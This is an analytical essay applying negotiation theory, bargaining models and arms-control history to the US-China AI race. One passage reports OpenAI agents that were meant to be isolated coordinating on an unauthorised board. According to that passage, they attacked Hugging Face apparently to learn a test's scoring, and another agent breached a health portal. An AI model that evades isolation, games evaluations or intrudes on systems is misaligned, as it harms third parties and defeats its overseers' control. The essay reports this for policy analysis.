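Zartman describes a hurting stalemate as arriving when the parties stop seeing their conflict as a prisoner's dilemma and start seeing it as a game of chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing the conflict, regardless of what the other does. In a game of chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other, the worst result comes when neither side gives way. The table applies both games to an AI race and ranks the outcomes for one government from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

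| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival pauses | 4 | 4 |
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It pauses while the rival races | 1 | 2 |

Bessent's remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma. He considers a Chinese victory the worst possible outcome, so China's refusal to pause is a reason for the United States to keep going. A leader who thought an all-out race would probably end in catastrophe for everyone would instead see a game of chicken, and would have a reason to stop first if the rival refused to.

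Even this change would not guarantee a deal, because a driver in a game of chicken can also win by convincing the other that he will never swerve. Zartman concedes that his theory seems to require parties to escalate a conflict until it hurts, and he calls the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship".

When Bessent says "China won't pause," he also denies that there is a way out. Zartman uses "requitement" for the belief that the other side will answer a concession with one of its own, and Bessent expresses the opposite belief. He might accept a mutual pause if he thought China would observe one, but he has not said so, and a Chinese official who heard him would have little reason to offer one.

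### Would pressure create a stalemate?

If China's hope of catching up is the obstacle to cooperation, one response is to remove that hope. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar argument, and export controls are the obvious tool. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department went further than before by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The restriction is meant to stop companies in several other countries from renting such hardware to Chinese firms (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

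China's early response looks like the resistance Zartman warns about. Its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times. Such threats are normal in a trade dispute and may mean little. Still, a Chinese leader who believes the United States wants to hold China back permanently could conclude that the country must make its own chips, whatever that requires.

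The United States and China are closer to a hurting stalemate in trade than in AI. Each has shown it can hurt the other, the United States by restricting chips and China by restricting rare earths and other minerals. The Straits Times describes both leaders as determined to avoid a confrontation that would damage their own economies, and they have kept a truce going. The truce covers trade, not AI development, but it suggests that the two governments settle when each believes the other can hurt it.

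### How race models treat the size of the gap

Economists and political scientists have modeled races in which developers can move faster by neglecting safety. In several models, the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of the follower. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented a simple version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

Suppose two developers differ in capability by Δ. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so the developer with the higher capability minus s wins. For each developer, winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a developer considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

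The follower can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which is worth about s − Δ. It will hold back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, this level is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce the risk to 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure enmity or how much safety slows development on such a scale, but they show why a narrow lead between hostile rivals is the worst arrangement.

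*The IAEA Solution* (Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, 2022) examines whether the leader could persuade the follower to leave the race, for instance by sharing knowledge with it. The size of the gap between them again decides whether the race can be avoided. Part of the reason is that a follower with, say, a 40% chance of winning gives up far more by withdrawing than one with a 5% chance, so it will want more in return.

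If the models are right, the present gap of seven months is worrying, because it is short enough for a follower to hope to take the lead with a burst of effort or by skipping a few tests. Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China won puts enmity near the top of the scale.

The models explain when a race becomes less reckless, while ripeness theory explains when rivals negotiate, so the two conflict less than they seem to. In the models, a large lead has this calming effect. Zartman expects negotiation when the stronger party slips and the weaker one rises, bringing the two close to equality. A very large American lead might allow American companies to be more careful and end China's hope of winning. But it would also strengthen Washington's belief that it would win, so the stalemate would still not be mutual, and the safety would last only as long as the leader chose to use its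 lead to be careful.

Near-equality carries its own risk, because a race is most dangerous while both sides think a little more effort will win it. Near-equality helps only when both sides have also concluded that the extra effort would fail.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, claims that great powers are already deadlocked, however far ahead one of them is. It argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the project could give that rival lasting dominance. The saboteur could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then openly attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each state can expect this, none can gain by racing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine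 of mutual assured destruction.

In Zartman's terms, the threat of sabotage would convince both sides that neither can win, and the danger of escalation would make the stalemate painful. The follower would need only the ability to break the leader's models or chips, even if it could not match them.

Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could not tell when to act. Nuclear weapons leave visible traces such as missile silos and test explosions, but a small team can advance AI by developing a better algorithm on hardware that looks no different from the outside. A state that relied on counting chips could miss the decisive advance and act too late, or mistake an ordinary project for a decisive one and start a needless conflict.

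Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not depend on perfect information. Frontier projects are large, employ many people and leave extensive records, so intelligence services have many ways to learn about them. A developer that does not know exactly what a rival has seen, or what would make the rival act, may be more cautious.

The reply is fairly persuasive about large projects, which would be hard to hide from a capable spy agency, but less so about timing. Even a government that knew everything happening in a rival's laboratory might not know whether the next model would be an ordinary improvement or too dangerous ever to run, since the developers themselves may not know.

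Zartman's emphasis on perception raises a further difficulty, because a threat produces a stalemate only if the people it is aimed at believe in it. Bessent warned that American military strength would be worthless if China pulled ahead in AI. He would be unlikely to say this if he expected the United States to be able to stop China by sabotage. He also did not give the danger of Chinese sabotage as a reason for restraint. Officials might keep such thoughts private, but judging by their public statements, MAIM describes a deadlock that could exist but that leaders do not recognise today.

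### Does continuing hurt?

So far the most visible harms from the race have been accidents, and the best documented is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attackers were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, but that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

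The attack hurt mostly companies, and governments much less. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian health portal that an OpenAI agent breached is Chinese, so Beijing could regard both episodes as an American problem. *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that Trump mentioned AI's "bad elements" in November, but only to say that they needed careful management. In the same speech, he said that AI is "unleashing extraordinary prosperity". He was describing something much closer to Zartman's comfortable stalemate than to a painful one.

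A shared fear of future accidents, such as losing control of AI, could in principle bring both sides to negotiate even though present losses have not. In Zartman's account, a hurting stalemate can rest on an expected catastrophe. His main example is South Africa, where he finds that both sides opened negotiations in 1990 because they feared what was coming, not because of casualties at the time.

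The comparison is limited because white South Africans also faced strikes, township revolts and international sanctions that had already caused a financial crisis, so they feared the future while already suffering considerable harm. They also faced an opponent they could not get rid of, and the African National Congress knew that it could not defeat them militarily. In Zartman's account, a looming catastrophe sharpens a stalemate and gives it a deadline. He does not claim that fear can replace a stalemate while one side still expects to win, and he considers preventive diplomacy unpromising because ripeness is hard to reach so far ahead.

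Fear matters more in Pruitt's version, where readiness is a matter of degree and intolerable risk is one of its sources. A frightened government can become somewhat readier even if it still hopes to win. That may be enough for exploratory talks, which need less readiness than full negotiations. This would explain why Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel in a year of serious AI accidents, while neither offered to slow down. But both governments also wanted calmer trade relations, which could also explain the talks.

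It also matters whether each side's fears lead it to seek the other's active help or only its restraint. Pruitt found warm, direct contact between enemies in South Africa and near Oslo, where each side needed the other's active help to reach its own goal. In Northern Ireland, where the British government wanted little from the Irish Republican Army except an end to its attacks, the two sides kept their distance and progress was much slower. The United States and China need each other's help against terrorists who might misuse AI, and against agents that escape from the other country's laboratories. In the AI race, however, each mainly wants the other to stop.

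A government that fears careless engineering can respond on its own by testing its models better and containing them more securely. It needs a rival's agreement only if it believes the race is making its companies careless. An accident that frightened both governments would therefore bring them closer to a mutual limit only if leaders on both sides blamed it on the race. Given the hardening that Zartman describes, they might well blame each other instead.

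## What terms would both sides accept as fair?

Even if leaders in Washington and Beijing both blamed the race, they would still have to agree on how to end it. The United States would probably want to stay ahead, and China would want to catch up or at least avoid falling further behind. Whether one agreement could satisfy both depends on what each expects to gain from racing.

### The bargaining range

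In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when fighting is so wasteful. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand.

Suppose that A and B dispute something they could divide, such as territory. If they fight, A has a probability p of winning all of it, so on average A gets a share p. Fighting also does damage worth a to A and b to B, in the same units. Fighting is therefore worth p − a to A, so A should accept any larger share. It is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B should accept any division that leaves A with less than p + b. Every share for A between p − a and p + b, known as the bargaining range, is better for both sides than fighting.

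Fearon was writing about war, so applying the model to AI is an inference. The contest would be an unrestrained race, and the prize would be the wealth and power that advanced AI brings. Suppose both governments expect the United States to end up with 0.7 of the prize, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 by racing. The United States would then refuse any share below 0.6, which is its expected 0.7 minus the loss from racing. China would expect 0.3 minus the same loss, so it would refuse any share below 0.2, and the United States could get at most 0.8. Both would prefer a deal that gave the United States between 0.6 and 0.8 to racing.

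This range disappears if both governments are too optimistic. If Washington believes it would get 0.9, it will refuse anything below 0.8. If Beijing believes that Washington would get only 0.5, it will not let Washington have more than 0.6, so no share meets both demands. In general, a deal is possible only if the two estimates of p differ by less than the sum of the two costs. Here the estimates differ by 0.4, and the costs add up to 0.2.

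Fearon argues that rational governments should be able to resolve such a disagreement by talking, because only one estimate can be right. They often fail because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each can get better terms by exaggerating. In AI, one example of this private knowledge is what a laboratory's unreleased models can do. Fearon also accepts that analysts with the same information may disagree because the world is complicated, though he does not count this as a fully rational cause of war. In AI, this kind of disagreement may matter as much as secrecy, since nobody has seen such a race finish.

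Fearon measures costs relative to the value of winning, so the same costs will seem smaller to a government that thinks everything depends on victory. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China won therefore implies a narrow range of terms that both sides would accept.

### When both sides fear a catastrophe

Now suppose that an unrestrained race has a probability r of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and that an agreement would remove this danger. Racing is then worth (1 − r)p − a to A and (1 − r)(1 − p) − b to B, and the range widens by r. With p at 0.7, costs of 0.1 each and a 25% risk, it goes from 0.6–0.8 to 0.425–0.875.

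The 25% risk is only an example. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026), an economic model of a mutual pause, uses 25% as its low case and 75% as its high case, and describes its numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

A shared fear could make a deal possible even between the two optimists, who put the American share at 0.9 and 0.5. The table shows what happens when one or both believe in the 25% risk.

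| Who believes in the risk | Least the US would accept | Most China would concede | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.6 | None |
| China only | 0.8 | 0.725 | None |
| United States only | 0.575 | 0.6 | 0.575 to 0.6 |
| Both | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.575 to 0.725 |

The range of terms both sides would accept widens most when both believe in the danger. If only one does, it widens only because that side will accept worse terms, and this may not be enough for a deal. Each government therefore has a reason to sound less frightened than it is. An American official who warned loudly about extinction might persuade Beijing only that Washington would make large concessions to get a pause.

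Countries that share a danger may also benefit unequally from avoiding it. Gan's model excludes this possibility by assuming that a pause leaves each country's share of strategic control unchanged. Both countries then gain from a pause, but China might dispute the assumption.

### Acceptable terms and fair terms

A division is acceptable if both sides prefer it to racing. It is fair if it satisfies some principle of justice, but the two sides may disagree about the principle. Many people would call an equal split fair, but in the first example the United States would prefer racing to a share of 0.5. Splitting the savings equally would give the United States 0.7. That division reflects each side's strength, which an American might consider fair and a Chinese official might not.

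Calculating governments would agree only to terms inside the range, but even those terms can fail. By the arithmetic, China should accept 0.21 when racing would bring it 0.2, but a government that found the offer humiliating might still refuse it.

Scholars have long disagreed about how much states care about relative gains, meaning whether a rival gains more than they do. Joseph Grieco argued in the 1980s that a government may turn down a deal that benefits it if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could later use the difference against it. Duncan Snidal replied that this worry weakens as more states take part. Robert Powell added that it depends on whether a state could use its advantage in a war without suffering unacceptable losses. The worry should probably be strong for AI, since two countries dominate the field and the technology has direct military uses.

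As Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states that care only about their own benefit will still disagree about which of several beneficial deals to choose, so disputes over terms do not prove Grieco right.

### Why a lasting deal is harder to negotiate

The same article argues that states may find it harder to agree on terms when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, contrary to the common view that this makes cooperation easier. A long future does make a deal easier to enforce, because each side can punish cheating later. But it also makes good terms more valuable, since they may last for decades. Both sides may then hold out, each hoping the other will give in first.

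Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting a lot in return. Fearon concludes that Dulles expected the Soviets to back down first and thought the arms race was worth continuing until they did. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of arms control, thinks most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine. If he is right, no bargaining range existed, whereas on Fearon's reading one may have existed for years while the Americans waited for better terms.

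American officials today have similar reasons to wait. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei raised its output very fast, its chips would provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A government that believes this would expect better terms next year. China might also wait if it expects its models to catch up.

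Fearon's evidence is weaker on whether bargaining is a bigger obstacle than cheating. He admits that historians can study only negotiations that took place, and that governments may have avoided others because they expected that no deal could be enforced.

Fearon also expects states to settle short agreements faster, because less depends on the terms. If that is right, Washington and Beijing might find a two-year limit with a fixed review easier to negotiate than a permanent ratio of computing power. They would then have to bargain again every two years, and the threat of later punishment for cheating would be weaker.

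### What there is to divide

Only one country can have a decisive lead in AI, but governments have several things to trade in AI. Fearon is sceptical of claims that a stake can't be divided, because governments can usually add payments or link one issue to another. France sold Louisiana to the United States, for example. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible stakes are really problems of commitment. Two rivals could draw lots for a throne, but the loser would have to be trusted to accept the result.

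The official strategies show what each side wants, though neither was written as an offer to the other. In July 2025, Washington published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* and Beijing published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, the American plan seeks global leadership, while China's prioritizes open-source models and cooperation. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes China's plan as opposing American hegemony, but finds that the two strategies are becoming more alike in practice, for instance in speeding up domestic use of AI.

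A freeze at today's level would leave the United States about seven months ahead in models and with most of the world's AI computing power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects Beijing to regard a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. China may describe it that way in public, but the bargaining range depends on how a deal compares with continuing the race, not with equality. A freeze should therefore appeal to China if it privately expects the gap to grow, and to the United States if it expects the gap to shrink. However, each government can find reasons to expect the opposite.

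**Chips and remote access.** The US government has already treated chip exports as something it can sell. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules requiring exporters to pay the government part of the revenue from certain sales to China. Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that the department then approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. If ten companies bought the maximum, their 750,000 chips would provide somewhat more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled into China. However, *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) notes that the trade truce Trump and Xi reached at Busan in 2025 did not change the chip controls.

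Remote access differs from chip sales because an American company can cut off a rented chip within minutes but can't take back one that has reached Shanghai. This makes renting safer for Washington to offer but less valuable to Beijing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended denying China access to any American or allied computing power that could give it a meaningful military advantage, and the November 2026 rule on renting moves in that direction.

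More chips would not make the two countries equal. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers also lack money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. An offer to relax export controls would still be valuable to China, but less valuable than the compute gap suggests.

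**Copying of models.** A Chinese promise to stop training on the output of American models would be valuable to Washington if copying explains much of China's progress, but nobody knows how much it explains. In Gan's model, knowledge that spreads from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. This figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, and it covers all spread of ideas, including published research. *2028*, an essay on global AI leadership, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by stopping both copying and the evasion of export controls. If American leaders believed that, they would want better terms than those based on today's gap.

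China's plan, in the English text quoted by Zvi in *The Week in AI Governance*, calls for "openness and sharing" and the removal of technical barriers. Beijing could cite this language to request more access to American research and chips. It would not justify copying that breaches a company's terms, but it suggests that Beijing would ask for something in return for tighter limits.

**Open-weight models.** Both governments say they support open models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists open-source AI among the things the US plan promotes. A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models would therefore contradict both countries' stated policy. It would probably hurt China more, because Chinese companies have used cheap open models to gain users abroad, which they could not do with Chinese chips.

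**Access for poorer countries.** Washington mainly offers poorer countries American products, as Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues. China's plan proposes sharing infrastructure and helping them use AI in farming, health care and education. Either government could present continued access to existing models as part of a fair deal. But poorer countries are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing, so terms that both powers accept could still leave them with little.

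### Three proposals and their terms

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, published Plan A in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Both would declare their computing power and open their research to view. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's goal of several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely".

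The plan would let China see American algorithms and give it time to catch up. Friedman thinks Washington would reject these concessions. But the plan would still let both economies grow enormously. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy roughly doubles every year in the scenario. That growth would make the deal attractive to two governments that wanted prosperity, but perhaps not to an American government that wanted above all to stay ahead.

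The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, Chinese regulators approve, American ones object, and the two presidents threaten each other until Xi gives way. In such disputes, each country would have the power to destroy the other's computing hardware. The critic doubts that either government would give a rival this power over its economy without knowing the rules. If China depended less on AI chips, for example, it would lose less from mutual destruction and could bargain harder.

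One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would improve on the present situation even without such rules, and invited better suggestions. He accepted that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more. In general, he wrote, the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal. This matches the bargaining-range model, in which a side that expects less from the race will accept a worse deal.

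The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt frontier AI development much sooner. A coalition led by the United States and China would keep limits on training and research in place until development could continue safely. Companies such as OpenAI could still sell their existing models, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

The draft treaty's rules are the same for everyone, but their effects would differ. The United States would keep its better models and could serve more customers with its larger stock of chips. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, which in return could not pull further ahead. If Fearon is right about lasting deals, both sides might also bargain especially hard because the treaty has no fixed end date.

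Stafford and Trager propose a trade in which the follower gives up only the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. They model this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though alliances as well as the treaty help explain why so few did.

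A deal in which the leader shares knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour it. The two could set a date and have the leader hand over all research completed before it, or have the leader disclose particular advances on a schedule. Simply paying the follower would not work. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and continue racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually be so far ahead that it no longer needed to pay, and the follower would foresee this.

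This trade is harder to arrange than the nuclear deal it is based on, for two reasons. General-purpose methods that improve a medical model may also improve a dangerous one, so the leader would struggle to find discoveries that were both valuable and safe to share. And if Chinese firms already copy American models, China might see little reason to restrain itself in exchange for knowledge it can partly get anyway.

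| | AI Futures Project: Plan A | Scher and colleagues | Stafford and Trager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds back | Both sides | Both sides | The follower |
| What the follower gets | Open research and time to catch up | An end to the leader's advance | Some of the leader's discoveries |
| Effect on the leader's advantage | Shrinks | Stays roughly as it is | Shrinks in what it shares, grows in what it does not |
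| End of the deal | Restart in 2040 | When development is safe | When either side stops gaining |

The last two entries for Stafford and Trager are inferences from how the trade would work.

### Naval ratios and missile counts

Great powers have agreed on relative arms limits before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at 1.75 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew Japan would accept 60% and could hold out for it.

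Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty partly because the United States could have built far more ships in an open race. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan's fleet more secure in its own waters. An AI agreement might similarly combine an unequal limit on computing power with looser trade controls.

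The naval bargain held for about fourteen years, but the powers soon competed in cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit. Japan had accepted a lower ratio in 1922, but many Japanese officers resented it, and a later government no longer considered it fair. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union show how much an agreement depends on what the parties count. Fearon finds that the main obstacles to the first agreement, in 1972, were disputes over which missiles to include and at what levels, more than fears of cheating. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054. The Americans accepted this partly because it did not count their bombers or their lead in missiles with several warheads.

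Congress then demanded equal numbers in future treaties. At Vladivostok in 1974, both sides agreed to the same ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers combined. Because the ceiling applied to the total, each side could still have more of the weapons it was best at.

AI negotiators would face the same choice of what to count. An equal ceiling on the size of each training run would look like parity, but the country with more chips could do more runs under it. An equal ceiling on total computing power would require the United States to shut down most of its data centres or let China build many more. Warships and missile launchers took years to build, while a better algorithm can change within months how much a fixed number of chips can do. An AI ratio that both sides accepted might therefore feel unfair much sooner than the naval one did.

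### Could the leader promise not to exploit its lead?

China might accept a deal that gives the United States a larger share of the benefits if it were sure that the United States would never use that advantage as a weapon against it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

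They think this is in America's own interest, since a frightened rival might start a war to stop an American breakthrough. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though other designs might have been better for winning a nuclear war.

A public promise is the simplest method. It is meant to be believable because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Patell and Guest call this tying hands. It works poorly here because the gains from breaking the promise could be enormous. American voters might not punish a president who broke his word to China and won, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to do so. Losing even a large financial deposit might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

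They also describe a "type shift" problem. The president who makes the promise may mean it but change his mind once domination becomes possible, or his successor may not share his commitment. Chinese leaders would have reason to worry about this, since they watched one American president start AI talks in 2024 and the next let them lapse.

For these reasons, Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to use such power against other countries. These include instructions requiring American models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. The instructions seem weaker, because whoever controls a model can usually retrain it. Stafford and Trager's exchange of knowledge avoids some of this difficulty, because China would keep its ability to resume the race and would not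 have to rely only on American goodwill.

Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to reassure China completely if it were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But China may doubt that such power is possible, or expect any American advantage to be temporary. An American promise would then need to hold only until China caught up or gained some other advantage. Even so, the most convincing measures are those that Washington could not easily reverse, and a government that regards AI leadership as a matter of national security is unlikely to want them.

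## Why would either side trust the other to comply?

China's doubts about an American promise of restraint are an example of a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to continued rivalry, but they never make one because both can foresee that one of them will later gain by breaking it. This can happen even if both are sincere today, since intentions and governments can change.

### When a shift in power breaks a deal

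In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out when this kind of temptation is large enough to cause a war. Suppose B is stronger than A today, but A is growing. To prevent an attack now, A can promise B a generous share of whatever they dispute for years to come. Once A has grown, it could get more by fighting than by keeping its promise, so it will demand new terms. B expects this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

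Say that fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and that B would win today with a probability of 60%. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize to B. If B waits and A's chance of winning rises from 40% to 60%, A can insist on 0.48, which is what it could then get by fighting, and B keeps 0.52. B does better by waiting. But if A's chance rises to 70%, A can insist on 0.56 and B keeps only 0.44, so B attacks now. The deal survives a rise of up to 25 percentage points. It breaks when the shift in what A could get by fighting is larger than what the two sides save by staying at peace. (The example leaves out whatever B collects while it waits, which matters little to governments that look far ahead.)

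The speed of A's gain matters as well as its size. If A gained the same 30 points over ten years, B would lose little by waiting one more year, and A could compensate B well in the meantime.

Powell was writing about war and territory, so applying the result to AI is an inference. The worry with AI is a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond agreed limits that gives one side a lead before the other can respond. Many people in both capitals seem to believe that advanced AI could change the balance of power within months. If they are right, a breakout would be the kind of large, fast shift in power that causes deals to fail.

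The terms of a deal can also shift power. Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 were both bargaining stakes and sources of military strength, so conceding them would weaken a state in the next round of bargaining. Fearon showed that this need not lead to war if each concession changes the balance only slightly. Powell finds that a large shift causes the breakdown. By this logic, Washington could sell chips to China in small batches and stop if relations soured. Handing over a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be a large shift that Washington could not reverse.

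Understanding the other side better does not necessarily help. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of them. Talks that clarified American and Chinese intentions might likewise show one government that it could not rely on the other. To solve a commitment problem, the parties have to change what each can expect to gain by cheating.

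### How likely must detection be?

Suppose that a government gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and loses L if the other side does find out in time. Count compliance as zero. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Compliance is at least as good when

p ≥ G/(G + L).

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Loss if caught in time (L) | Chance of timely detection needed |
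|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 |

In the first row, inspectors can miss one breach in three and still deter cheating. In the second, cheating brings a decisive lead worth ten times as much, so inspectors can miss only about one in twenty. The last row shows that raising the penalty in proportion can also offset a bigger gain from cheating.

Detection is "in time" only if it leaves a response window, which is the time a state has between detecting a breakout and suffering an irreversible disadvantage. If a government learns of a breakout after the other side has secured its advantage, the cheater still gets G in this calculation, so even complete knowledge of the violation does not deter cheating.

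The penalty, L, will usually come from the injured state itself, which can answer a violation by, for example, resuming development. This ability is called self-help, and there is some evidence that it works. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reports a study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was the key to compliance. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and "unilateral restraint is rare." Britain, France and the Soviet Union made their acceptance of the 1925 ban on poison gas reciprocal, declaring that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it.

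Morrow studied how armies behave during wars, where each side can see fairly quickly that the other has used gas or bombed a city. A secret training run is much harder to detect. Reciprocity can also allow an accident to end mutual restraint. In August 1940, German bombers that had flown off course hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon abandoned the restraint they had shown over bombing cities. An AI company that exceeded a limit without telling its government could cause a similar breakdown.

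The formula treats governments as calculating, leaves out false alarms, and depends on G, which no one can measure for AI. It still shows why beliefs about AI affect how much verification a government will demand. Bessent's warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won implies an enormous G, so an American government that shared his view should insist on near-certain detection. A government that expected any AI lead to be temporary could accept a much lower chance of detection.

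### Why arms control is rare

Reaching a required detection rate of 95% might take more inspectors, but governments often refuse to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why.

In one model of arms control, fear of secret cheating does not explain why states avoid agreements, though it is the usual explanation. A state can remove that fear by giving the other side enough access to its territory. Suppose inspectors could see everything and what they saw had no other military use. A state that began to build forbidden weapons would then gain nothing from having signed, since its rival would notice at once and respond as it would have without an agreement. Under these conditions, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

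What inspectors see usually has other uses. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. This creates a transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough for the inspecting state to be confident that it would catch a violation, but not so much that the state would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. No agreement can work if the access needed for that confidence would also make exploitation the better choice.

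States can avoid the trade-off if they can monitor each other well enough from outside, with satellites and spies. If they need access, how much it reveals depends partly on what they are limiting. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling bombs from it. The first would need inspections of a few large plants, while the second would need visits to many military bases, because assembling a bomb is a small job that a state could disguise as testing of ordinary explosives. The country also matters, since inspectors learn less that is new in one with a free press and civilian-owned factories than in one where the army owns the factories and the government hides the condition of the economy.

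Three sets of cases support the theory. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Americans had good reason to insist on access, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Without full inspections, nobody could confirm that the programmes had ended, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

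Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its own weaknesses. The powers did limit battleships, and Coe and Vaynman think this was because spies could count them without permission.

During the Cold War, most Soviet-American agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. SALT became possible as both grew more confident in this kind of monitoring. The main exception, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, included inspections, which the two governments accepted after coming to see the trade-off as mild.

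Together these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman claim only that a severe trade-off arose at times in each setting, not that it caused all of that spending. They also chose the cases for their variety rather than at random. Still, the theory explains why some of these negotiations succeeded as well as why others failed, which a general fear of cheating does not.

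### What inspectors of AI could learn

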